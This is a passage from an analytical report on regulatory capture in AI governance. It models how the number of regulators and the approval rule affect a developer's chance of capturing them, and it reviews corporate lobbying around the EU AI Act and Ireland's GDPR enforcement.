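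Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can remove their incentive to invest in good tests. Suppose good tests cost a regulator €1 million for each company, and the government pays €2 million for each violation it finds. If the tests are good enough to make companies behave safely, there are no violations to find and the regulator loses €1 million per company. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. A regulator with good tests would then net €1 million for each safe company, while one with poor tests would risk losing its payment.

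This requires a government that can find the violations private regulators miss. Bova and colleagues say that a regulatory market needs a vigilant government regulator to assess its effects, and that AI companies might buy up the start-ups meant to regulate them. In an international market, governments would have to agree on who acts as the government regulator. If they chose one organization, a developer could try to capture that organization instead of the private regulators below it.

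## When does adding regulators lower the chance of capture?

Adding regulators lowers the chance of capture if a captor needs to control several of them to get its way, and can raise it if controlling one is enough. Additional regulators also offer less protection if the same influence could capture all of them together. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how these conditions interact.

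### One regulator or five

Suppose a developer wants to release a dangerous AI model and has a 20% chance of capturing any one regulator. A captured regulator approves the model and an honest one refuses. If a central body decides alone, the developer succeeds 20% of the time.

Now suppose there are five regulators, each with the same 20% risk. The risks are independent, so capturing one regulator makes it no easier or harder to capture the next. The outcome depends on how many approvals the developer needs:

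- If any one regulator can approve the model for everyone, as under mutual recognition, the developer fails only when all five stay honest. The chance of that is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, so the developer succeeds 67% of the time.
- If a majority decides, the developer has to capture at least three regulators, and succeeds 5.8% of the time.
- If every regulator must approve, the developer has to capture all five. The chance is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03%, which is about one attempt in 3,000.

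*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same arithmetic to study organizations whose members make honest mistakes about which projects to accept. If each of n members approves a bad project with probability p, the chance of at least k approvals is the sum of C(n, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−j</sup> for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n members.

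National regulators may be easier to capture than a central body, for example because they have fewer experts. Under majority rule, five independent regulators are still less likely to be captured as a group than the central body, as long as the developer's chance of capturing each one is below about 33%. If any one regulator can approve, that chance must be below 4.4%, which means each regulator must be much harder to capture than the central body.

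| Who must approve | Developer's chance of success if risks are independent | Chance with a common cause (explained below) | Risk per regulator at which five independent regulators match one central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | 20% | 20% | – |
| Any one of five | 67% | 50% | 4.4% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 11% | 33% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% | 72% |

It can be hard to tell which row describes a real system. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a scheme in which private auditors inspect medical device makers, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single auditor's report. It argues that an auditor might capture one government but is unlikely to capture "five or six or more". This argument matches the last row, and it holds if any government that stays honest can expose a bad auditor.

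However, a manufacturer needs only one favorable auditor, so the "any one" row applies. The scheme had 14 auditing organizations in August 2018. If a manufacturer had an independent 5% chance of capturing each, it would have a 51% chance of capturing at least one. The scheme's overseers observe some audits, which should reduce this risk.

Bova and colleagues did not model capture, but they similarly suggest that even powerful companies would struggle to collude with most of the private regulators in a market. This difficulty would protect the public only if a company needed most of the regulators to collude.

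### When one influence reaches every regulator

Independence is a strong assumption, since regulators may rely on the same experts, data or methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some shared influence captures all five regulators. Otherwise, the developer has an independent 11.1% chance of capturing each one. Each regulator's overall risk is still 20%, because 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.111) = 0.2.

The developer's chance of success falls from 67% to 50% if approval from any one regulator is enough, but rises from 5.8% to 11% under majority rule and from 0.03% to 10% if all five must approve. The strictest rule loses nearly all its protection, even though no individual regulator has become easier to capture.

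The developer still captures one regulator in five on average, but its successes now come in clusters. This hurts a developer that needs only one regulator, because capturing the other four at the same time gains it nothing, and it more often captures none. It helps a developer that needs all five, because it is more likely to capture them all at once.

At one extreme, the developer would always capture either all five regulators or none, and its chance of success would be 20% under every rule, the same as with a central body. At the other, it would always capture exactly one, so it would succeed every time under the first rule and never under the other two.

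The result could be closer to the second case if capturing one regulator made others harder to capture. For instance, an AI institute in China might become more suspicious of a model if it believed Washington had pressed the American institute to approve it. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that this kind of negative dependence between groups can make majority decisions more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed.

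Adding more regulators does not remove the risk from a common cause. With 101 regulators instead of five, the developer would still win a majority vote about 10% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that a shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

Adding regulators lowers the chance that a developer captures a majority only if each regulator's risk of capture is below 50%. Suppose a shared influence raises that risk to 40%, and the regulators are otherwise independent. The developer then captures a majority of five regulators 32% of the time, but a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. If the influence raises each regulator's risk to 60%, the chance of capturing a majority increases from 68% with five regulators to 85% with 25.

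*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a common cause can weaken a majority, using nine language models as the voters. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong on the same 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

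Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between two members' errors, and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 among the nine real models, which came from seven families, so they were worth 2.2 votes. The five regulators in the imaginary example have a slightly higher correlation, 0.44, and are worth 1.8 votes. AI models are not regulators, though, so Kohli's result does not show how closely regulators' failures are related.

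### The cost of demanding more approvals

The table counts only dangerous models, so it seems to favor requiring every regulator's approval. But honest regulators can also reject safe models by mistake. Sah and Stiglitz stress that when an organization requires more approvals, it accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) includes both kinds of error in a theory of organizational reliability and uses it to analyze how NASA's structure contributed to the loss of the space shuttle.

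Suppose each of five honest regulators mistakenly rejects 10% of safe models, independently of the others. If all five must approve a model, 41% of safe models are rejected, compared with fewer than 1% under majority rule.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Imagine 100 models, of which 90 are safe and bring a benefit of 1 unit each if released. The other ten are dangerous and cost 50 units each, and their developers try to capture the regulators with the same chances of success as before. The average net benefit is then:

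| Approvals needed | Independent risks | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One central body | −19 | −19 |
| Three of five | 60 | 34 |
| Four of five | 79 | 32 |
| All five | 53 | 3 |

When regulators' risks of capture are independent, requiring four approvals out of five works best. When the risks have a common cause, a simple majority does slightly better, because requiring a fourth approval does little to stop a shared influence but still blocks some safe models. Correlated capture therefore weakens the case for both strict approval rules and having many regulators.

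### When the captor wants to stop a decision

The results reverse if the captor wants to block an approval rather than obtain one. When all five regulators must agree, a captor that wants to block a decision needs only one of them. If the risks are independent, its chance of success is 67%, compared with 0.03% for a captor that wants approval. When any one regulator can approve, the blocker has to capture all five. Majority rule gives both kinds of captor a 5.8% chance.

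A developer might use a captured regulator's veto to block a new safety rule, or to keep a rival's model off the market, which is the kind of protection from competition that worried Stigler. Requiring unanimity therefore favors whatever happens by default when regulators fail to agree. If developers need permission to release a model, the default is no release. If they can release models unless all five regulators agree to intervene, a developer can go ahead after capturing just one.

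Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". After making concessions through the final night, the majority settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains open. Løvold writes that the United States also helped to weaken the text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

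Russia used its own vote, so this was not necessarily capture. But a company that opposed the rules would have needed only one friendly government to block them. If each of 128 countries had an independent 1% chance of blocking an agreement, at least one would do so 72% of the time.

### Captors who plan ahead

In the model, each regulator is captured at random with a fixed probability. Real captors choose whom to approach and what to offer, so the chance of capture under majority rule can be much higher than 5.8%.

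*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbors who own a green space that a builder wants to buy cheaply. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbors oppose it. Suppose each would lose $10,000 if it went through. The builder offers each neighbor one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

Each neighbor then does better by voting yes. If the other two vote the same way, the third vote changes nothing, so the neighbor gains a cent by voting yes. If the other two split, the neighbor's yes decides the outcome, but the builder covers the loss. All three therefore vote yes. No single vote is decisive, so the builder has no losses to cover and gets the land for three cents.

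The trick works for a committee of any size and any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the builder would have to pay all three neighbors in full. The trick also depends on the neighbors caring only about the outcome. If a regulator's reputation suffers whenever it votes for a dangerous model, even when its vote makes no difference, a token bribe is no longer enough. The neighbors could also protect themselves by making a binding agreement to vote no.

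Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find a similar weakness. A captor can publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, and each member accepts because the proposal seems certain to pass anyway. They conclude that larger committees are cheaper to capture, while combining a stricter majority requirement with more diverse members makes capture more expensive.

By contrast, *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) finds that extra members can deter bribery if every member has a veto. In the paper's model, the captor has to pay all the members and persuade the one who is hardest to corrupt. Suppose approval of an AI model is worth €100 million to its developer, while the AI model could bring society anything from a €100 million gain to a €100 million loss, and members care five times as much about a euro for themselves as about a euro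 of public benefit. Five equally corruptible members would be needed to make bribery unprofitable. If their corruptibility varied widely around the same average (following an exponential distribution), three would be enough.

Threats are harder to deter than bribes because a captor that wins has to pay the bribes it promised but does not have to carry out its threats. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore predict that a committee has to be larger to deter capture when threats are possible. This is especially relevant to powerful states, which can threaten to withdraw funding or impose trade restrictions.

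Name-Correa and Yildirim also find that when investigating a project is costly, only one committee member does it and the others rely on that member's judgment. Five AI institutes with vetoes might leave the testing to whichever had the best access to the model. A developer would still have to bribe all five, but it could mislead them all by giving incomplete data to the one that ran the tests.

### Partial capture and uneven harm

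The model also treats each regulator as either captured or honest, but influence is often partial. A developer might persuade all five regulators to shorten a test by a week without controlling any of them. Even a rule requiring five approvals would then let through dangers that only the longer test could find.

Finally, the model counts every success for the captor as equally harmful. Suppose each of the five regulators decides only for its own market, and the markets are the same size. On average, the developer gets the dangerous model into 20% of the world's market, whether there are five regulators or one central body. With a central body, the developer has a 20% chance of reaching every market. With five independent regulators, the chance of reaching every market is 0.03%, but the chance of reaching at least one is 67%.

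If the harm stays within each market, as it might with a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, five regulators may be safer than one, because the honest ones can warn the others and help them recover. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, its release in one market could endanger people everywhere, so five separate regulators would create more opportunities for disaster than one.

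## What does lobbying in the European Union show about a central regulator?

The European Union is the closest existing thing to an international AI regulator. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries, and a single office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models. If a central regulator attracts corporate lobbying, the effect should be visible there. But the EU has an elected parliament and courts that can overturn its decisions. A new global body would probably lack both, so it might be easier to capture.

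### Who decides and who supervises

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal, and usually both have to accept the final text. Lobbyists can approach Commission officials before a proposal exists, suggest amendments to members of Parliament, or persuade a national government to argue their case in the Council. Once a law has passed, they can still try to influence the guidelines, codes and technical standards that spell out how to comply with it.

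Under the AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities in the member states supervise most other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also lists an AI Board, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum. The EU is therefore a central regulator for AI models but closer to a network of regulators for many of their uses.

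The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This authority makes the AI Office less dependent on developers' goodwill than Britain's AI Security Institute, although it still needs enough experts to use it. Because these powers took effect only in August 2026, most of the evidence about lobbying concerns how the EU wrote its rules rather than how it enforces them.

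### What companies spend in Brussels

The best-known figures on lobbying come from two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They add up what companies and trade associations declare in the EU Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's declared spending rose by 55.6% in four years:

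| Year | Declared annual spending | Registered organizations | Full-time lobbyists | Share of spending by the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €97 million | – | – | 33% |
| 2023 | €113 million | 651 | 699 | 35% |
| 2025 | €151 million | 733 | 890 | 32% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of organizations grew by 13% and their average spending by 19%, so bigger budgets contributed more to the rise in total spending than new arrivals did. The ten largest spenders accounted for about a third of the total throughout. In 2025 they included Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, but also the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and the trade association Digital Europe, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025).

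The latest figures cover a narrower group. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, counts 23 technology companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million a year in lobbying spending. Together they declare €73 million, 57.8% more than in 2020.

AI developers now have a good deal of direct access to the European Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the seven American companies that met the Commission most often between 2025 and September 2026, as Kitson (2026) reports in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. American companies were 9% of those counted but had 19% of the meetings.

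These figures have several weaknesses. The register is voluntary, and companies face no fines for false entries. They declare spending in bands, and the campaigners' 2026 report uses the bottom of each band. Transparency International EU found that payments to outside consultancies do not automatically appear in a company's own total. The totals also cover all digital policy and do not separate out spending on AI.

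Some entries in the register overstate lobbying budgets. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff and the lobbyists made corrections worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.5 million were additions. The rest came from reducing inflated budgets or removing entries. The campaigners stress under-reporting, but their complaint uncovered much more money that companies had declared by mistake than money they had left out. For this reason, the campaigners excluded 16 implausibly large entries from their 2026 total.

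### Lobbying on the AI Act

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI entered the negotiations over the AI Act late, which left the rules for it fairly vague. OpenAI was among the companies that tried to influence those rules. In June 2023 Time magazine reported, based on documents obtained through freedom of information requests, that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. The final Act does not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. It gives their developers separate duties, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk.

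Many European companies also opposed strict rules. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned of high compliance costs. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a national champion to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, but both governments may also have sincerely feared that Europe would fall behind.

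OpenAI got the classification it wanted, but there was a good argument for it. The same model can write birthday invitations and rank job applicants, so judging it by its most dangerous use would burden many harmless ones. The law also gave developers new binding duties, despite opposition from three large member states. The evidence shows that OpenAI pushed for a change and that the law changed in its favor, but not that OpenAI caused the change or that the public was worse off for it, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

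### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left the details of developers' duties to a Code of Practice, because the usual process for writing technical standards was too slow to meet the Act's deadlines. The AI Office organized the drafting, and independent experts led it. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups could comment, but developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts. Critics cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* complained that the process favored industry over civil society.

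The Commission published the Code in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* says that industry influenced it significantly and that it gives developers considerable discretion over how to comply. That discretion is convenient for developers, but a detailed test written in 2025 could have been useless by 2026. The AI Office also had to consult developers because they knew most about how their models worked.

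Meta refused to sign the finished Code, so privileged access did not produce a text that every developer liked. But Meta gave up fairly little by refusing, because the Code is voluntary and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. The unequal access may have mattered more here than it would have in the negotiations over the Act, because Parliament did not have to approve the Code.

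### The digital omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticized the EU's AI and data protection rules in a report on Europe's competitiveness. Less than two weeks later, Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", that claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

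President Trump then added to the pressure by threatening tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. According to Kroet, the Commission was still saying in October 2025 that it was not considering a pause in the AI Act. On November 19, it proposed pausing part of the Act in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

At five workshops the Commission held while preparing the package, 114 of the 138 participants represented companies and nine represented civil society organizations. Such workshops are meant to find practical problems with existing rules, which partly explains the imbalance. But the people the rules protect also have practical experience of them, and hardly any attended.

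Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the package, and it became law in July 2026:

- It delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.
- It added two bans, which came into force on December 2, 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists a ban on explicit deepfakes among the changes.
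- It extended some exemptions for small companies to slightly larger ones.
- It gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement, including over certain systems built on general-purpose models, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Many companies had wanted the delay, but lobbying is not the only plausible reason. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses were worried because they did not have enough standards and technical guidance. Many member states had also not finished setting up their enforcement authorities. There is a reasonable case for postponing a law that companies do not know how to obey and governments cannot enforce. That case would be weaker if companies had helped to cause the delay through their seats on the European committees that write the standards, but showing this would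 need separate evidence.

The omnibus is poor evidence that developers of general-purpose models have captured their regulator. It left their main duties in place and strengthened the AI Office, which supervises them. Meta complained that the Commission's proposal "falls significantly short" and called for a pause in introducing other digital laws. Developers may still have welcomed the AI Office's stronger role, since dealing with one office is simpler than dealing with 27 national authorities.

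A second part of the package, which would change data protection law, was still before Parliament and the Council in July. Duffy (2026) writes in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that Germany and Ireland support the technology companies' campaign to weaken these rules. Companies lobbying in Brussels can therefore get help from national governments, even when the regulator is central.

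### Do the biggest spenders win?

Research on earlier EU laws suggests that money alone does not make lobbying succeed. In *The contextual nature of lobbying*, Klüver (2011) used software to estimate the positions of 2,696 interest groups across 56 policy issues from their answers to Commission consultations. Success depended on the relative size of a group's coalition and on how much attention the issue received. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

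Klüver (2013) explains this as an exchange. EU institutions need information, public support and the backing of economically important companies, and they give influence in return. Influence depends on how much a whole coalition can offer, even if its members never coordinate. On this theory, Meta would gain less by doubling its own lobbying budget than by finding European manufacturers who agree with it. This may be why it wanted its open letter to look like the work of European business.

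Voltolini, who reviewed Klüver's 2013 book on EU lobbying, points out that the method misses groups that skip the consultations and lobby in other ways. The method also cannot show how a successful coalition persuaded officials.

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that business loses more often than citizen groups, such as environmental and human rights organizations. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and used a scale from 0 to 100 to place each participant's position, the final outcome, and the "reversion point", which is what would have happened without a new law. The data include 1,043 positions taken by interest groups, 651 of them by businesses and their associations.

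A group succeeds if the outcome is closer to what it wants than the reversion point is. Its score is |x − R| − |x − O|, where x is its preferred position, R is the reversion point and O is the outcome. On a proposal to make car tires quieter, manufacturers wanted no change, so their position and the reversion point were both 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The outcome was about 75, so the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75 and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

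| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gained more than 5 points | 39% | 65% |
| Lost more than 5 points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score | −2 | 25 |
| Average when groups disagreed strongly | −9 | 28 |
| Average when they disagreed less | 10 | 16 |
| Average when Parliament shared the decision | −3 | 31 |
| Average when Parliament had a limited role | 24 | 14 |

Business still scored about 20 points lower after Dür and colleagues accounted for differences such as technical knowledge and distance from the Commission's position. Unlike Klüver, they found no consistent benefit from having more allies. The two studies measured success differently, so comparing them does not settle whether having more allies helps.

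Lobbying can work and still produce a low score. Suppose developers want no AI rules (0) and the EU would adopt very strict ones (100) without lobbying. If lobbying brings the outcome down to 40, the developers score −40, even though they removed more than half of the regulation. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that they measure success and not influence. They also studied only issues that had reached a formal proposal, so they could have missed cases where companies prevented a proposal.

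The score also depends on the existing law. When the EU was negotiating the original AI Act, the reversion point was little or no AI regulation, so any binding rule was a loss for companies that wanted none. By the time of the omnibus, the reversion point was the Act. If the Act stood at 80 on the scale and the delay lowered it to 65, the same companies would score +15.

Dür and colleagues explain their results partly by the Commission's wish to pass new laws, which made it a natural ally of groups that wanted more regulation. With the omnibus, the Commission wanted to loosen the rules, so companies that favored deregulation had its support. The finding that business often loses may therefore apply less well when the EU is removing rules than when it was adding them.

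Business did much better when Parliament had a limited role and governments made the decision. The Commission drafted the Code of Practice through a different procedure, but also largely outside Parliament. A global AI body run by government officials might be vulnerable to business lobbying for the same reason.

### What else came to Brussels

The concentration of power in Brussels attracted lobbyists, but it also made their lobbying easier to track. The Financial Times compared the EU's lobbying register with the Commission's and Parliament's meeting records and found that Google had held 302 meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239 (Andersen 2026, *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*). A journalist who wanted similar figures for 27 national regulators would have to search 27 sets of records, if such records existed.

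The companies' opponents gathered there too. When the campaigners published their latest figures in June 2026, the news agency AFP reported them around the world. In *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, uses the figures to draw attention to corporate lobbying.

Nobody has measured what the same companies would spend if each member state regulated AI models separately. The figures therefore show that a central regulator attracts lobbying, but not that a network would attract less.

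A central regulator also gives foreign governments a single place to apply pressure. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The fine fell under a competition law for digital markets, not the AI Act. But the AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the officials who supervise AI developers answer to politicians who have to worry about tariffs. An AI regulator outside the Commission might be better protected, although 27 separate regulators could each face the same threat with less economic power behind them.

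Companies still have more access than their opponents, despite public scrutiny. In 2025 companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' personal staff, and business associations had another 29%. Non-governmental organizations had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission.

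## What happens when companies can choose the weakest regulator?

The AI Act puts general-purpose models under one office in Brussels, but in other fields the EU lets a single national authority decide for every member state. If companies can choose that authority, they may need to influence only the most lenient one. The EU's rules on personal data and medical devices have been in force long enough to show whether this happens.

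### How one country comes to decide for all

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a company that operates in several countries a single lead regulator. This arrangement is called the one-stop shop, and a typical case goes through six steps:

1. The company's main establishment determines its lead regulator. This is normally its head office in the EU, or another EU office if managers there decide how to use personal data.
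2. Someone complains to any national authority, which passes the case to the lead regulator.
3. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. The other authorities have four weeks to object.
5. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022* (2023) explains that the Board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it misses its deadline of one or two months.
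6. The lead regulator issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many technology firms. Ireland is the European base of 16 of the top 20 global technology companies, according to a speech by EU justice commissioner Michael McGrath quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU digital regulation omnibus central to the EU's competitive framework*. Verdict points to Ireland's comparatively low corporate taxes as a reason. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin years before the GDPR, so they probably did not choose Ireland for its privacy regulator.

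Even so, the arrangement gives Ireland a reason to be lenient. Suppose a strict ruling would be worth €2 to each of the EU's 450 million residents but would cost Ireland €50 million in jobs and taxes. EU residents would gain €900 million in total, but Ireland's 5.5 million residents would receive only €11 million. An Irish government that cared only about its own residents would oppose the ruling, even if no company lobbied it. The Data Protection Commission is legally independent, but the government appoints its leaders and funds it.

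### Fines before and after the Board stepped in

On the day the GDPR took effect, the campaign group NOYB complained to the Belgian authority about how Meta's Instagram obtained users' consent. Belgium passed the complaint to Ireland six days later. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry in August 2018 and sent its draft decision to the other authorities in April 2022, 43 months later. The Board ruled less than four months after Ireland referred the dispute to it.

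Ireland proposed fining Meta €18 million to €23 million for failing to explain its data processing clearly. Authorities from ten countries objected to parts of the proposal. The German authorities calculated that the fine was about 0.03% of Meta's turnover and 0.72% of the legal maximum. The Dutch authority said Meta would earn the money back in a few hours.

The final fine was €180 million, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). Part of the increase punished Meta for processing data without a valid legal basis, a breach that Ireland had not found. The Board also ordered changes in two other prominent cases:

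| Case | Ireland's proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Instagram advertising, 2022 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook data transfers, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The WhatsApp draft figure comes from BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*, which reports that eight authorities objected. Across the three cases, the Board's rulings raised proposed fines of at most €73 million to €1.6 billion.

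The largest increase is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. In the Facebook case, Ireland had proposed ordering Meta to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, which could have disrupted its business more than a fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* records that all the other authorities supported this order and only four of 47 objected to the absence of a fine. The EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) says the Board considered the breach very serious and told Ireland to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum.

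These are also cases in which the authorities disagreed. *Data Protection Commission* (2022), a letter in The Irish Times defending the Irish regulator, said that its European counterparts had approved its work in over 90% of cases. But that rate is not very reassuring if the remaining cases include the ones that matter most to the largest companies.

The Board's power depends partly on the information the lead regulator gives it. In the Instagram case, the Board's secretariat asked for documents from the investigation, and Ireland declined to send them. Ireland said that the file was sufficient and that Meta had to have a chance to answer any evidence used against it, but that Ireland would provide documents the Board considered necessary. The concern about fairness is legitimate, but the refusal shows that a body that hears appeals can suffer from information dependence too.

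### Slow cases and unpaid fines

According to RTÉ, Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said in 2021 that Ireland had decided only four of the 196 cases in which it was the lead regulator. But ComplexDiscovery's *EU Agrees on GDPR Cross-Border Enforcement Reform* reports that by September 2023 Ireland had completed 79% of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead regulator.

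Part of the explanation may be that a regulator can close a complaint without deciding it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 163 by amicable settlement and six by decision, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). A settlement may give one person their data quickly, but it does not establish whether the company treated millions of others unlawfully.

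Defenders of Ireland's Data Protection Commission can point to its workload and its large fines. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and 11,734 concluded cases. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* puts its fines that year at nearly €531 million, almost half of the European total of €1.1 billion. Nearly all of the Irish amount came from a single €530 million fine against TikTok. But Ireland would be expected to issue the largest fines, because it supervises the companies with the highest turnover.

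In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The inquiry began in February 2020 and covered only Google's conduct before then, so the fine came more than six years after that conduct.

Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish courts must confirm a fine before the state can collect it, as Bracy explains in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026). Of the 15 large inquiries the regulator had concluded, 13 were in litigation.

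Des Hogan, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, told an Irish parliamentary committee that large platforms had challenged all but two of the fines against them, using "very well-resourced legal teams" (Irish Examiner, *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*). Some challenges also affect orders other than fines. By June 2026 the regulator was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

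A company based in Ireland gets Irish court procedure as well as an Irish regulator, and the court delays affect people in every member state. These delays are not evidence that the regulator is captured.

New EU rules that apply from April 2027 address delays before a case reaches court. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* says that regulators will have 12 months to resolve simple cases and 15 months, with possible extensions, for complex ones. The rules also let authorities close a complaint early if the alleged violation has stopped. This could clear backlogs, but it might also teach companies that they can break the law until someone complains. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* says that Parliament also wanted authorities to share an electronic case file. This would help other regulators challenge a weak draft decision.

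### A former lobbyist as commissioner

In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of three data protection commissioners. A rival candidate complained because one member of the interview panel had worked as a lawyer for technology companies, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

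The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission to act. RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment* reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had no power over such appointments. Ryan disagreed, saying the Commission had acted against Belgium over similar behavior. The Irish justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the process. Hogan, who had gone through the same process, called it independent and rejected the criticism.

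Bracy reports that Sweeney promised to stay out of decisions on two former employers, Meta and the payments company Stripe, and on related matters from the years Sweeney worked there. Sweeney was at Meta from 2015 to 2021. If the promise covers only matters from those years, Sweeney could still rule on what Meta does now. Sweeney also argued that regulators need more people with industry experience. Such people could indeed make a regulator less dependent on companies' explanations.

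The appointment does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since nobody has shown that it changed a decision. It also came years after the low draft fines, so it cannot explain them. It matters because people in 26 other member states depend on the Irish regulator to supervise Meta, but their governments had no say in who would lead the regulator. The Board's power to correct draft decisions does not let it choose who writes them.

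Critics of Irish leniency may also have mixed motives. Helen Dixon, who led the regulator until 2024, said that other countries' complaints about Irish corporate tax sometimes spilled into meetings of EU data regulators, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes 'politicised'* (2025). She also acknowledged that the European system was slow.

### Certifiers paid by manufacturers

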